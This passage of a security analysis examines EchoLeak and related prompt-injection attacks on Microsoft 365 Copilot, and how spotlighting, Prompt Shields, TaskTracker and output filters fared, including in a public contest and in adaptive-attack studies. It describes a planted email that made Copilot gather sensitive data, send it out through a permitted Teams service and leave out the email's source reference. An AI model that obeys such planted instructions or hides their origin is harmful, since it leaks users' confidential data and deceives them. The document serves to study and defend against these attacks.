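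Labelling keeps both texts in one context. The software marks each passage with its origin and sensitivity, carries those marks over to the reply, and checks them before the reply can cause anything to leave the firm. Marta would see her comparison as plain text, but the browser would not load an image whose address the model had written under the influence of outside mail. Copilot would do worse with "Reply to this client with the delivery dates from our project plan", because that request, like the theft, sends inside data out in response to an outside message. The software would have to refuse or ask her to confirm. If it asked many times a day, she might start approving without reading.

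### A new class of flaw?

Ravia presents scope violations as a new threat, unique to AI applications, that existing public safeguards do not address. He accepts that EchoLeak fits categories on the list of AI application risks kept by OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, and that indirect prompt injection fits it best. He argues for a more specific category by comparison with buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a section of memory than it can hold and overwrites what lies next to it. A stack overflow is a buffer overflow in the stack, the area of memory that also stores the address a function returns to when it finishes. Once engineers had singled out stack overflows, they could place a known value, called a canary, in front of the return address and stop the program if the value had changed.

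The canary works because a program can check whether its value has changed. Aim Labs' corresponding defence is a guardrail meant to detect scope violations as they happen. The company sells this guardrail, so it has a commercial reason to distinguish it from rivals' filters. Ravia treats an outside email that refers to information beyond itself as the warning sign, but many honest emails do the same, such as a client's request for the figures in last month's report. A guardrail would have to judge the sender's purpose and what the user wants, which is much harder than comparing two values.

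Willison sees no new pattern in EchoLeak and no need for a new term. He sees the old problem of mixing trusted and untrusted text, combined with a way for data to get out. In June 2026, The Next Web similarly grouped EchoLeak with two later data leaks in Microsoft's Copilot products and said prompt injection makes old web flaws dangerous again. Even the former Aim team uses the broader term. Simonovich summarises the ReLeak chains as prompt injection that turns emails into data theft.

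Willison is right about the class of flaw, and Hardy's story suggests that the weakness is older than language models. Aim's term is still useful for choosing a repair. A developer who treats EchoLeak as prompt injection will probably look for a better detector, while one who treats it as a data leak will close the route through Teams. Neither repair changes how Copilot put a stranger's email and the hospital bid into the same context when Marta asked about holidays.

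## How did Microsoft respond to the report?

Aim's researchers reported the chain in January 2025 to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates flaws in Microsoft's products. Gruss recalled in an interview for Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025) that the center called the work "super groundbreaking". Microsoft reserved a catalogue number for the flaw on 9 April, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a European vulnerability database.

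Gruss says Microsoft attempted a fix that month but found further problems around the flaw in May. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* differs slightly, reporting that Microsoft had a hotfix ready by April but held it back because of the new problems. TechSpot seems to be retelling Goldman's interview, so Gruss's own account is safer to rely on. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May, as do Reddy and Gujral, who add that Microsoft made the change on its own servers. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June, the day Aim made the chain public. Aim had waited for the complete fix, and Gruss hoped publication would make other vendors "wake up".

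By Gruss's count, Microsoft took five months to fix EchoLeak, which he called "on the (very) high side". He attributed the delay partly to the novelty of the problem, because it took time to find the right teams inside Microsoft and explain it to them. Microsoft fixed the ReLeak chains faster. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that Cato submitted them between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the first on 17 September and the last on 15 November, so the slowest fix took between 12 and 16 weeks.

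### Nothing to install, and no known victims

Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so a change there reaches every customer at once. The CVE entry for EchoLeak is therefore tagged "exclusively hosted service" and lists no version number. In its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft wrote that it had fully mitigated the flaw, that users did not need to act, and that it had issued the CVE number for transparency. The same sentences appear in Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824*, which covers a later Copilot flaw that also let outsiders obtain data.

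This arrangement spares customers work, but they have to rely on Microsoft's account of the fix. When a company ships a patch, outsiders can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what changed. With Copilot, they can only repeat the attack and see whether it still works.

Microsoft marked the flaw as not exploited, and a spokesperson told Goldman that the company had dealt with it "before our customers were impacted". Ravia said more cautiously that Aim Labs was not aware of any affected customers. On 14 June 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also recorded no exploitation, although it judged that attackers could automate the attack.

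Only Microsoft could search Copilot's records for earlier attempts, and neither its advisory nor its statement to Goldman describes such a search. Victims would have had little to report, because the attack email told Copilot not to mention it. The absence of known cases is therefore only partly reassuring.

### Why the flaw has two severity scores

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical). The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5 (high). CVEfeed's log of changes to the entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), dates the NVD score to 10 July, a month after Microsoft's.

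Both used version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which calculates a score from the values an assessor picks for eight properties. They agreed on six of the values. The attack works over a network, is not complex, requires no account or user action, exposes confidential data to a high degree, and does not make the service unavailable. These values set the ease-of-attack part of the score at about 3.89.

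They disagreed about integrity, meaning whether an attacker can alter data. Microsoft rated the loss of integrity as low and the NVD saw none. The formula combines the losses of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), counting a high loss as 0.56, a low one as 0.22 and none as 0:

loss = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

This gives 0.56 for the NVD and about 0.657 for Microsoft.

The other disagreement was about scope. In this system the word has nothing to do with Aim's "scope violation". Scope changes when a flaw in one component does harm beyond the resources that the same security authority controls. The NVD left it unchanged and Microsoft marked it as changed, which brings in a steeper formula:

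- scope unchanged: score = 6.42 × loss + 3.89
- scope changed: score = 1.08 × (7.52 × (loss − 0.029) + 3.89)

The second line omits a correction too small to matter here. The results, rounded up to the next tenth, are 7.5 and 9.3. Scope accounts for 1.1 points of the 1.8-point difference, and integrity accounts for the other 0.7.

The NVD's integrity rating fits the steps of the attack better than Microsoft's. Ravia writes that the attack compromised Copilot's "data integrity", but none of the steps he describes alters anyone's files. Microsoft may have been thinking of the attacker's influence over Copilot's reply, but it gives no reason in its entry. Microsoft's scope rating is easier to defend, because a flaw in Copilot exposed documents that other services store and protect.

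Both assessors recorded that the attack needs no user action, which is also open to doubt because the victim has to ask Copilot a question. If they had counted that question, the scores would have been 8.2 and 6.5.

### What Microsoft has not said about the fix

The public description of the flaw is one sentence, which says that "Ai command injection" lets an attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft has not said whether it closed the forwarding service in Teams, extended the link filter, retrained the classifier, or changed which emails Copilot retrieves. Its spokesperson promised Goldman "additional defense-in-depth measures" but did not name any.

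Reddy and Gujral give two details about Microsoft's response without citing a source for either, and they had no access to Copilot's internals. They write that Microsoft's patches "reportedly" added options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts, and that Microsoft now strips reference-style Markdown links and embedded images from incoming mail. The second change would be only a partial fix, because the links that got past Microsoft's filter were in Copilot's answers.

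These gaps matter because the possible repairs protect against different attacks. Closing the Teams service would stop this chain, but attackers could still find another permitted service that forwards requests. A rule about which emails may enter Copilot's context would protect against undiscovered chains.

### Aim's interest in the story

Most of what outsiders know about the attack and its fix comes from Aim, a company that sold guardrails against such attacks. Ravia's write-up promotes those guardrails, and Gruss told Goldman that Aim was offering clients interim measures. Cato Networks, which also sells AI security products, bought Aim in September 2025, according to Faisal.

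Aim's commercial interest gives little reason to doubt that the chain worked, since Microsoft accepted the report, thanked Aim, and rated the flaw more severely than the NVD did. But that interest is a reason for caution about the claims that would help sell a guardrail: that the threat is new, existing safeguards do not address it, and large companies are terrified. Such claims also spread. Gruss told Goldman that organisations experimenting with AI agents were "super afraid", and TechSpot then wrote that many Fortune 500 companies reportedly were.

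Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since it sells both Copilot and the security software around it. This gave it strong reason to stress that customers were safe and to say little about how close they had come to harm.

### The strategy of July 2025

On 29 July 2025, seven weeks after the advisory, the Security Response Center published an article on how Microsoft defends its products against indirect prompt injection. The article does not name EchoLeak. Its example of a data leak that Microsoft had blocked is Johann Rehberger's earlier one, which used Markdown images.

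Microsoft groups its defences by when they act. The first group is meant to prevent an injection from working. It includes carefully written system instructions and spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions. Next, Prompt Shields scans material for injections before the model answers. Microsoft sends the resulting alerts to the Defender portal, where a customer's security team can compare them with other signs of an attack.

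The last group is meant to limit the damage when an injection succeeds anyway. It includes access rights and sensitivity labels on files, blocks on known ways of sending data out, and a requirement that the user approve certain actions. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, for example, but the user has to send it.

Microsoft also divides defences into probabilistic and deterministic ones. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even if the system contains a model whose behaviour varies. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences, but it says nobody yet knows how to detect injections deterministically, so it uses probabilistic ones to make attacks harder.

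The difference grows with the number of attempts. If each email has a chance p of getting through and the attacker sends n of them, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a set of probabilistic defences stops 199 emails out of 200, an attacker who sends 200 emails still has a 63 per cent chance that at least one works. This assumes the attempts are independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure would do better. Resending a blocked email achieves nothing against a deterministic defence.

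The guarantee covers only the attack that the designers specified, however. Copilot's link filter and the browser's image policy were both deterministic by Microsoft's definition, yet EchoLeak got past both. The filter removed the notation it was programmed to remove, and the browser contacted only the sites its policy allowed. Both worked as designed, but their designs had gaps. Aim's researchers needed patience to find these gaps, but once they had, the method would have worked every time the model wrote the right address.

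Microsoft says its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections". It compares this with the way software companies treat memory bugs, which let an attacker overwrite parts of a program's memory. Programmers fix the bugs they find, but they also assume that some remain and add protections that make them hard to exploit. These protections include stack canaries and data execution prevention, which marks areas of memory that hold data so that the processor won't run their contents as code.

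The comparison supports planning for failure, but it makes language models look easier to secure than they are. Programmers can fix a memory bug once someone reports it, so the other protections are a backup. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix, so defenders have to rely mostly on limiting its effects. Data execution prevention also enforces a separation between data and instructions that language models lack.

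On the same premise, Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact. Besides data theft, its examples are an assistant that sends phishing links to the user's colleagues in the user's name and one that runs an attacker's commands on the user's computer.

By this test, Microsoft could call EchoLeak fully mitigated as soon as the data could no longer leak, even if Copilot would still have followed the email's instructions. That is a reasonable way to decide which reports need an urgent fix, but it means customers can learn little from a closed case about whether the model has become harder to mislead.

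### What Microsoft has added since

In February 2026, Microsoft wrote about web pages whose "Summarize with AI" buttons can sway an assistant's later recommendations. It said it was still adding protections to Copilot and that several behaviours described earlier could no longer be reproduced. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (June 2026) extends the layered defences to assistants that remember things between conversations. An attacker can plant a false memory that takes effect long after the text that carried it has left the context, whereas the EchoLeak email could act only while it was in the context.

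Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, written for organisations that build their own AI systems, turns the premise of July 2025 into an instruction: "Assume indirect prompt injection will happen". Its list of defences is longer and aimed at agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The defences include software that detects when an agent departs from its original task, a second model that audits the first, and privileges that expire after each use. Information-flow control, the approach behind FIDES, was among Microsoft's research projects in 2025 and is now a recommended practice. Microsoft warns that the extra layers can slow a system down and block legitimate actions. The page advises developers and does not establish which of these defences protect Copilot.

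The change most closely related to EchoLeak came on 9 July 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced that Defender for Office 365, its email security service, would look for prompt injections in messages. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), the service treats a message containing one as high-confidence phishing and quarantines it. Microsoft planned to move the feature from preview to general release in early September. It is on by default, but only the more expensive plans include it.

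A quarantined email never reaches the mailbox, so Copilot cannot retrieve it. The service must first recognise the email as malicious, which the classifier failed to do in EchoLeak. Cato reported its three new chains while this protection was in preview. Faisal does not say whether the protection was active in Cato's tests, but he reports that Cato found Microsoft's protections against cross-prompt injection stopped none of the three.

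### Where each layer stood in EchoLeak

Most of the safeguards that Ravia describes acted near the end of the chain, when data was about to leave. At retrieval, Copilot checked only whether the user was allowed to read the email. The July 2025 strategy includes system instructions and spotlighting for when the model reads planted text, but Microsoft has not said whether Copilot applied spotlighting to emails in early 2025.

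| Step in EchoLeak | Layer meant to stop it | Part of the strategy | Kind of defence | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email brings in instructions | Classifier for cross-prompt injection | Detect | Probabilistic | The email read like guidance for staff |
| Copilot retrieves the email for an ordinary question | None specific to outside senders | None | None | The user had the right to read the email |
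| The model follows the email and picks out sensitive data | System instructions, and spotlighting if Copilot used it | Prevent | Probabilistic | The model obeyed the email anyway |
| The answer contains an outside link or image | Link filter | Limit impact | Deterministic | The filter missed a second Markdown notation |
| The browser requests the image | Content security policy | Limit impact | Deterministic | A permitted Teams service passed the request on |
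| The answer hides where the instructions came from | Source references | Not mentioned | Probabilistic | The email told the model to leave the reference out |

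## Do spotlighting and Prompt Shields stop injected instructions?

Spotlighting and Prompt Shields act earlier in an attack than Copilot's link filter and the browser's image policy. Spotlighting is meant to keep a model from obeying instructions in a planted email, and Prompt Shields is meant to detect the email before the model answers. Microsoft classes both as probabilistic, so their value depends on how often they fail and how hard the attacker tries.

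### Three ways to mark outside text

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed altering outside text before it reaches the model, so that the model can tell where it came from. The system instructions describe the alteration and tell the model not to obey anything in the altered text. Hines and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, described three versions. For an email that reads "Lunch is at noon.", the model would receive:

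| Mode | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<< Lunch is at noon. >>` |
| Datamarking | `Lunch^is^at^noon.` |
| Encoding | `THVuY2ggaXMgYXQgbm9vbi4=` |

Delimiting puts a marker before and after the outside text. It adds little overhead because it leaves the text unchanged. But in a long email the markers are far apart, and an attacker who learns what they look like can type a false end marker. Hines and colleagues included this mode for comparison and advise against using it.

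Datamarking puts a marker between all the words, so a sentence in the middle of a long email is marked as clearly as the opening line, and an attacker cannot escape by imitating the end of the marked area. An attacker could still copy the marker, so Hines and colleagues suggest choosing a new one at random for every request. Drawing five characters from a set of 50 gives 312.5 million possible markers, and a leaked marker is useless for the next request. The researchers also suggest inserting the marker at random points, because text written without spaces would otherwise go unmarked.

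Encoding rewrites the whole text in another notation. The example above uses base64, which represents any data with 64 plain characters. Capable models can read base64 directly, and the encoded text looks nothing like a sentence from the user. But some codes are easy to exploit. ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original text. An attacker could send an email already in ROT13, and the software would turn it into plain English. Hines and colleagues recommend a code that an attacker cannot exploit in this way, such as base64.

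The modes also differ in how they affect a model's performance on ordinary tasks. In four standard language tests, including reading comprehension and judging the sentiment of film reviews, GPT-3.5 did as well with datamarked text as with plain text. It did much worse with encoded text, sometimes making mistakes or inventing content while decoding. GPT-4 could handle encoded text in most of the tests. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models and datamarking for the rest.

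All three modes preserve the meaning of the text, so the model can still read a planted instruction and act on it.

Hines and colleagues write that they lack a clear understanding of why this works. They compare it to old telephone networks, which sent control signals down the same line as callers' voices. Engineers moved the signals to frequencies that speech rarely reaches, which ended accidental interference, but hobbyists learned to play the tones and make free calls. Telephone companies solved the problem by moving the signals to a separate channel, which current language models do not have.

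Google's researchers give a less favourable explanation in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). They inserted a marker into emails every eight characters and found that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack's trigger phrases, which made the model less likely to recognise them. Summaries mostly kept their quality. If this explanation is right, the markers may not help the model much in identifying where the text came from, and they might be less effective against attacks that don't depend on particular phrases. The researchers also expected weaker protection in some languages.

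### How spotlighting did in 2024

Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting on three OpenAI models, the newest of which was the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They generated 1,000 documents, each with a planted variation of one simple attack, an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword.

Without a defence, GPT-3.5 followed the injected instructions in 50 to 60 per cent of summaries. A plain warning in the system instructions made almost no difference. Delimiters halved the rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1 per cent and encoding cut it to zero. When answering questions about a document, GPT-3.5 still followed the injected instructions 8 per cent of the time with datamarking and 1.8 per cent with encoding. GPT-4 followed them 1 per cent of the time with datamarking.

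The paper's summary describes the results as a drop in attack success "from greater than 50% to below 2%", and Microsoft repeated those figures when it turned the technique into a product. For GPT-3.5, only encoding achieved that result, but GPT-3.5 was also the model that encoding made much worse at its tasks.

Hines and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole reply, so a proper summary that also mentioned the keyword counted as a failure. This count would have missed EchoLeak, which left Marta's answer about holidays intact and added an image to it. The researchers report the same trends under a looser count that included any visible effect on the reply. But all their attacks asked for one keyword, and nobody rewrote the attacks to get past the defence.

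### From research to a preview feature

Microsoft announced the spotlighting technique in March 2024. At its Build conference in 2025, it added spotlighting to Prompt Shields in public preview. Microsoft described the feature as able to block unsafe content before it reaches the model, which goes further than the paper, where spotlighting only marks text.

Microsoft's current documentation still lists spotlighting as a preview feature that is off by default. The feature uses base64, the strongest and most demanding of the three modes. Microsoft warns that encoding increases the number of tokens, which can raise the customer's bill and push large documents over the model's input limit. It also warns that the model sometimes mentions base64 in replies to users who never asked about it. The documentation covers a service for developers who build their own applications, so it does not establish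 whether Copilot uses spotlighting on email.

### What Prompt Shields does

Prompt Shields inspects text without changing it. *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* (Zarfati, 2024) introduced it as an extension of an earlier Microsoft detector for jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get a model to break its own rules. One shield checks what the user types, and another checks documents, emails and other outside material. *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks* (Ho, December 2024), a Microsoft feature, describes Prompt Shields as a fine-tuned model, meaning one trained further for a single job.

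Microsoft keeps updating the classifier as new injection techniques appear. According to Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, the company trained and tested it on eight languages: Chinese, English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Japanese and Portuguese. Its quality may vary in other languages.

The shield for documents can scan material that arrives with the user's request and content that a tool returns, such as search results. It then reports whether it detected an attack and whether it filtered the text out.

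The developer decides what happens to flagged text. In "block" mode, the service stops it. In "annotate" mode, the service only attaches a warning, and the attack goes ahead unless the application acts on that warning. For developers who get too many false alarms, Microsoft suggests switching from blocking to annotating or exempting trusted sources from scanning, though both changes weaken protection.

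### A low false-alarm rate over millions of emails

Suppose a large company receives 10 million emails a month, and 1,000 of them contain planted instructions. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of legitimate emails. These rates are invented, but both would be good for such a classifier.

- attacks caught: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- attacks missed: 0.05 × 1,000 = 50
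- honest emails flagged: 0.001 × 9,999,000 ≈ 10,000

The security team would see about 10,950 warnings a month, and fewer than one in eleven would be real. If the system blocked every flagged email, Copilot would ignore about 10,000 legitimate messages, perhaps including the hospital email Marta was asking about. If it only showed warnings, people would soon get used to dismissing them.

The company could set the classifier to flag only texts that it scores as very suspicious. If this lowered the false alarm rate to 0.01 per cent and the share of attacks caught to 70 per cent, the team would see about 1,700 warnings, 700 of them real, and 300 attacks would get through. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

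The number of missed attacks in the first setting could also rise above 50. Those 50 got through because of their wording, and an attacker who finds a wording that works will send more emails like it. The 95 per cent rate applies to last month's emails and may not hold for next month's.

### Why an ordinary email is hard to classify

Zarfati, who co-wrote the spotlighting paper, explained in 2024 why planted instructions are harder to spot than jailbreaks. A jailbreak often contains telltale language, such as an order to ignore earlier rules. A planted instruction can be a plain request that would be harmless if the user had typed it, so its wording alone may not reveal the attack.

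Microsoft trained the document shield to look for commands that are out of place. Microsoft's documentation lists commands that falsify information, gather data, defraud the user or spread malware, and gives the example of a document with instructions for an assistant to publish a false security warning on the company's blog. Few legitimate documents contain such instructions. The EchoLeak email read as guidance for staff, which made it much closer to the mail that the classifier has to let through.

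*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three publicly available detectors, two of them versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, on instructions planted in documents. They missed between 22 and 97 per cent of the instructions, depending on the detector and the type of instruction. The detectors gave these wrong answers high confidence scores, so a developer could not have found the missed attacks by looking for uncertain scores. The test did not include Prompt Shields, but it gives an idea of the size of the problem for similar products.

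### Watching the model as it reads

Microsoft's researchers have also tried to detect an injection by its effect on the model. In Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, this method is called TaskTracker. It relies on activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. The software records them once when the model has seen only the user's request, and again when it has also seen the outside document. It then subtracts one set from the other:

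change = activations(request + document) − activations(request)

If Marta asks for a summary of an ordinary report, the model's task stays the same as it reads the document. If the document contains an instruction that the model takes as its own, the model's activations shift differently than they do with an ordinary report. Abdelnabi and colleagues call this shift "task drift". A simple classifier learns to distinguish the two kinds of change without judging whether a sentence looks malicious or relying on the model's reply.

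The classifier was trained on harmless planted tasks, such as trivia questions, and then tested on malicious ones. Results are given as ROC AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen clean text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On six models, the best classifiers scored 0.99 or more. In a direct comparison, TaskTracker scored 0.996, Prompt Shields 0.988 and Meta's Prompt Guard 0.974.

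Results were less clear on a harder internal Microsoft collection, which included long documents, several languages, computer code and subtly worded instructions. TaskTracker scored 0.934, while Microsoft's own text classifier, which had trained on similar material, scored 0.959. After researchers retrained TaskTracker on that kind of material, it scored 0.989.

The researchers also tried to fool TaskTracker with planted text presented as a step in the user's task, and with text telling the model to lie about its instructions, but neither worked. They suspected that very long instructions might make the signal less clear, and they left testing stronger attacks to others.

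To use TaskTracker, an operator must be able to read the model's activations, and a company that only rents access to a model usually cannot. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that a separate, smaller model could do the detection. It would read the same text as the main model but might not react to it in the same way. In July 2025, Microsoft listed TaskTracker under research, not among the defences in its products.

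### A contest with a simulated mail assistant

Microsoft tested all these defences against human attackers in a public contest, described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). The contest opened in December 2024 and was still running when Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025. Over two phases, 839 people made 461,640 attempts. Microsoft usually gives a figure of 370,000 prompts, which is the number of attempts in the first phase. About 170,000 of those were distinct texts.

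Each contestant played a stranger who could send one email to the user of a fictional mail assistant. The user asked a fixed question, a search picked out emails, and a language model answered from them. The model could also send email. A contestant won if the message came up in the search, got past the defence and made the model send a specified email to a specified address. On the hardest task, which most resembled EchoLeak, the model's email had to contain a profit forecast from another message in the mailbox.

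Contestants did not see the model's replies, but they learned which of these steps had succeeded. They also knew how each defence worked in general, and failed attempts carried no penalty. The assistant ran on either Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

The defences were spotlighting, Prompt Shields, TaskTracker and a "judge", a language model with instructions to look for injections. On some levels contestants had to beat all of them at once. For the first phase, the results were:

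| Defence | Teams that solved the profit-forecast task on GPT-4o-mini | Average failed attempts before a team's first success | Working attacks caught in a later replay | Honest emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 53% | not reported | does not detect | does not detect |
| Prompt Shields | 60% | 89 | 60% | 0% |
| TaskTracker (using Phi-3) | 44% | 159 | 76% | 4% |
| Judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% | 5% |
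| All together | 17% | not reported | up to 99.8% | 10% |

Fewer than 1 per cent of all attempts in the first phase succeeded from start to finish, in large part because of the defences. The detectors flagged about 21,400 of the roughly 24,400 attempts that made the model send exactly the right email. But a low success rate per attempt gave little protection against people who kept trying. Three in five of the teams that attacked GPT-4o-mini behind Prompt Shields on the hardest task eventually extracted the forecast.

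Prompt Shields was the weakest detector in the contest, where people wrote attacks to get past it. It had scored 0.988 in the TaskTracker paper, which used attacks from existing collections. Microsoft updated the classifier for the contest's second phase, and the new version caught 68 per cent of the first phase's working attacks but only 49 per cent of the second phase's. Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute the classifier's weakness to the many instructions in real emails. They propose that future detectors consider whom an instruction addresses and whether the user asked for the action.

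Prompt Shields had the best record on legitimate email, flagging none of 1,000 messages from the public archive of Enron, the collapsed energy company. A sample of that size cannot rule out a small false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 0.3 per cent, a test on 1,000 emails would still produce no false alarms about one time in twenty, yet the filter would wrongly flag about 30,000 of every 10 million legitimate emails.

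The full stack has a much clearer drawback. It flagged one in ten legitimate emails, which would be a million a month at the company in the invented example. Abdelnabi and colleagues accept that no one could deploy it without further adjustment. They measured the 99.8 per cent in a separate analysis, so the table does not show that a single detector setting would produce both that figure and the one-in-ten rate.

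In the second phase, no team beat the full stack when it protected GPT-4o-mini, but at least three beat it when it protected Phi-3. The GPT-4o-mini result is the contest's best for layered defence, though Microsoft had changed many things at once. It had added stricter system instructions, newer detectors and a list that blocked the first phase's attacks and close paraphrases of them. The second phase also left out the two tasks that involved a real search.

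The contest's attacks still worked against models that came out later. Reused unchanged, attacks that had succeeded in the contest worked 58 per cent of the time against GPT-4o and 23 per cent against GPT-5. On earlier tests built from fixed templates, GPT-5 had failed in at most 0.2 per cent of cases. The replays of contest attacks tested the models alone, without Prompt Shields or the other detectors.

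### When the attacker adapts

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a defence's security can be meaningfully judged only by testing it against adaptive attackers, who learn from each failure and adjust. A fixed list of attacks shows how a defence copes with what attackers have already tried. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences using automated search and more than 500 human contestants. Most of the defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

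Spotlighting was one of the 12. In a simulated office where an AI agent handles tasks such as messages and payments, the standard attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, while the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Human contestants found 265 ways to get past it.

Nasr and colleagues say they tested a version of spotlighting that marks text with delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had already advised against, so their result does not directly measure datamarking or base64. It still counts against the general approach, because they found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked on models with and without the defence. The attacks did not need to forge a marker if they could make the model treat the planted request as part of the user's task.

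Later studies also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though by smaller margins. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests spotlighting and six other defences on two small open models. On one model, the highest attack success rate, averaged across the defences, rose from 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones. On the other, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones.

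*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences against an AI attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail used ordinary program code to check the model's replies before delivering them, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

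Newer models are harder to mislead but still not safe from a persistent attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) used Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon was also the most resistant model tested. It resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 66 per cent when the attacker had the largest budget.

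None of these four studies tested Prompt Shields, so the contest remains the best public evidence on how it does against people who adapt. Contestants may have had an easier task than a stranger who emails Marta, because they learned after every attempt how far they had got, while he learns only whether his server received anything. But he can first test his email on his own account until it works, since Microsoft sells Copilot licences to businesses and offers Prompt Shields to developers. Aim's researchers also got past Copilot's classifiers from outside.

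### Microsoft's defence of imperfect layers

Microsoft said in its July 2025 strategy that it uses these tools to make attacks harder and does not expect them to be enough on their own. In the Prompt Shields documentation, it warns that the tool may miss attacks and tells developers to always add further checks. Hines and colleagues wrote that spotlighting creates separation but is not perfectly secure.

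Microsoft has not always been so careful. In Ho's article, published the month before Aim reported EchoLeak, Microsoft product manager Ken Archer told businesses they could build AI applications "with confidence by closing off these attack vectors". A customer who read only that statement would have expected more protection than a classifier can provide.

The contest supports the claim that these defenses make attacks harder. Teams failed an average of 89 times before getting past Prompt Shields and 506 times before getting past the judge, and the combined defenses stopped most teams altogether. This protection is useful, especially against criminals who send the same crude message to thousands of companies.

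A person writing emails by hand might take days to make 506 attempts. A program can make them with little effort, and attackers can now use capable models to write the emails. When Abdelnabi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to write 500 new attacks in the style of the contest's successful ones, 90 worked against the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2, without any revision. As attempts become easier to make, defences that only force attackers to make more of them become less useful.

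That makes the limits on Copilot's output more important. Once Simonovich's December 2026 chains had passed the classifier, only those limits could keep the model from reaching the attacker's server.

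## Can restricting Copilot's output stop data leaks?

Before EchoLeak, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a simpler leak to Microsoft. Planted text made an AI assistant put the user's data into the address of a Markdown image, and the user's browser sent the data to the attacker's server when it requested the image. Microsoft then blocked that route so that the data would not reach the attacker even if the model followed the planted text.

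Microsoft says it also looks for variants of the reported case and tries to protect against the general class of problem. Researchers have since found leaks that test this approach. In each one, the model had already obeyed the attacker, and only the limits on Copilot's output could still stop the data from leaving.

### What each restriction guarantees

Once Copilot's link filter removes an address, that address can't carry data out, however persuasive the planted text was. To protect Marta, the filter has to recognise every notation that the page turns into a link or an image, which it failed to do in EchoLeak. It also has to finish before her browser acts on the answer. It doesn't check links that Copilot writes outside the answer, such as in a document.

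The content security policy checks requests instead of text, so it works however the image link is written and whenever the image appears. It stops Marta's browser from fetching an image for this page directly from an unlisted site. However, a listed site could still pass her data on, as the Teams service did in EchoLeak. The list of image sources also doesn't cover links that Marta clicks, because a click opens a new page, or requests that Microsoft's own servers make.

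Where Microsoft cannot sufficiently detect or block a harmful result, it relies on the user's explicit consent, as with the emails that Copilot drafts in Outlook. Microsoft accepts that this makes the product less convenient, but says it can be very effective against both leaks and unintended actions. No draft goes out unless the user decides to send it, but this prevents a leak only if she notices the sensitive information. If planted text made Copilot add the price of a hospital bid to a three-line reply to a supplier, she would probably see it, but she might miss it in a two-page meeting summary.

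User consent also helps only when the software asks for it. Browsers load images without asking, and a browser that asked about every image would be unusable.

A leak from October 2025 shows that users can choose to click a link without knowing that it will send their data to a stranger. Cyber Security News describes how the researcher Adam Logue planted text in a file that made Copilot draw a diagram using Mermaid, a text notation for diagrams. The diagram looked like a button that would open the document's sensitive contents, but its link contained data from the user's emails. Logue pointed to a similar flaw in Cursor, a code editor, where a diagram could load a remote image without a click.

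### SearchLeak: an image that loaded before the clean-up

SearchLeak, an attack that the data-security company Varonis published on 15 June 2026, got past the clean-up of Copilot's answers and the browser's image policy with one click. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the attack has three parts and fails if any one is missing.

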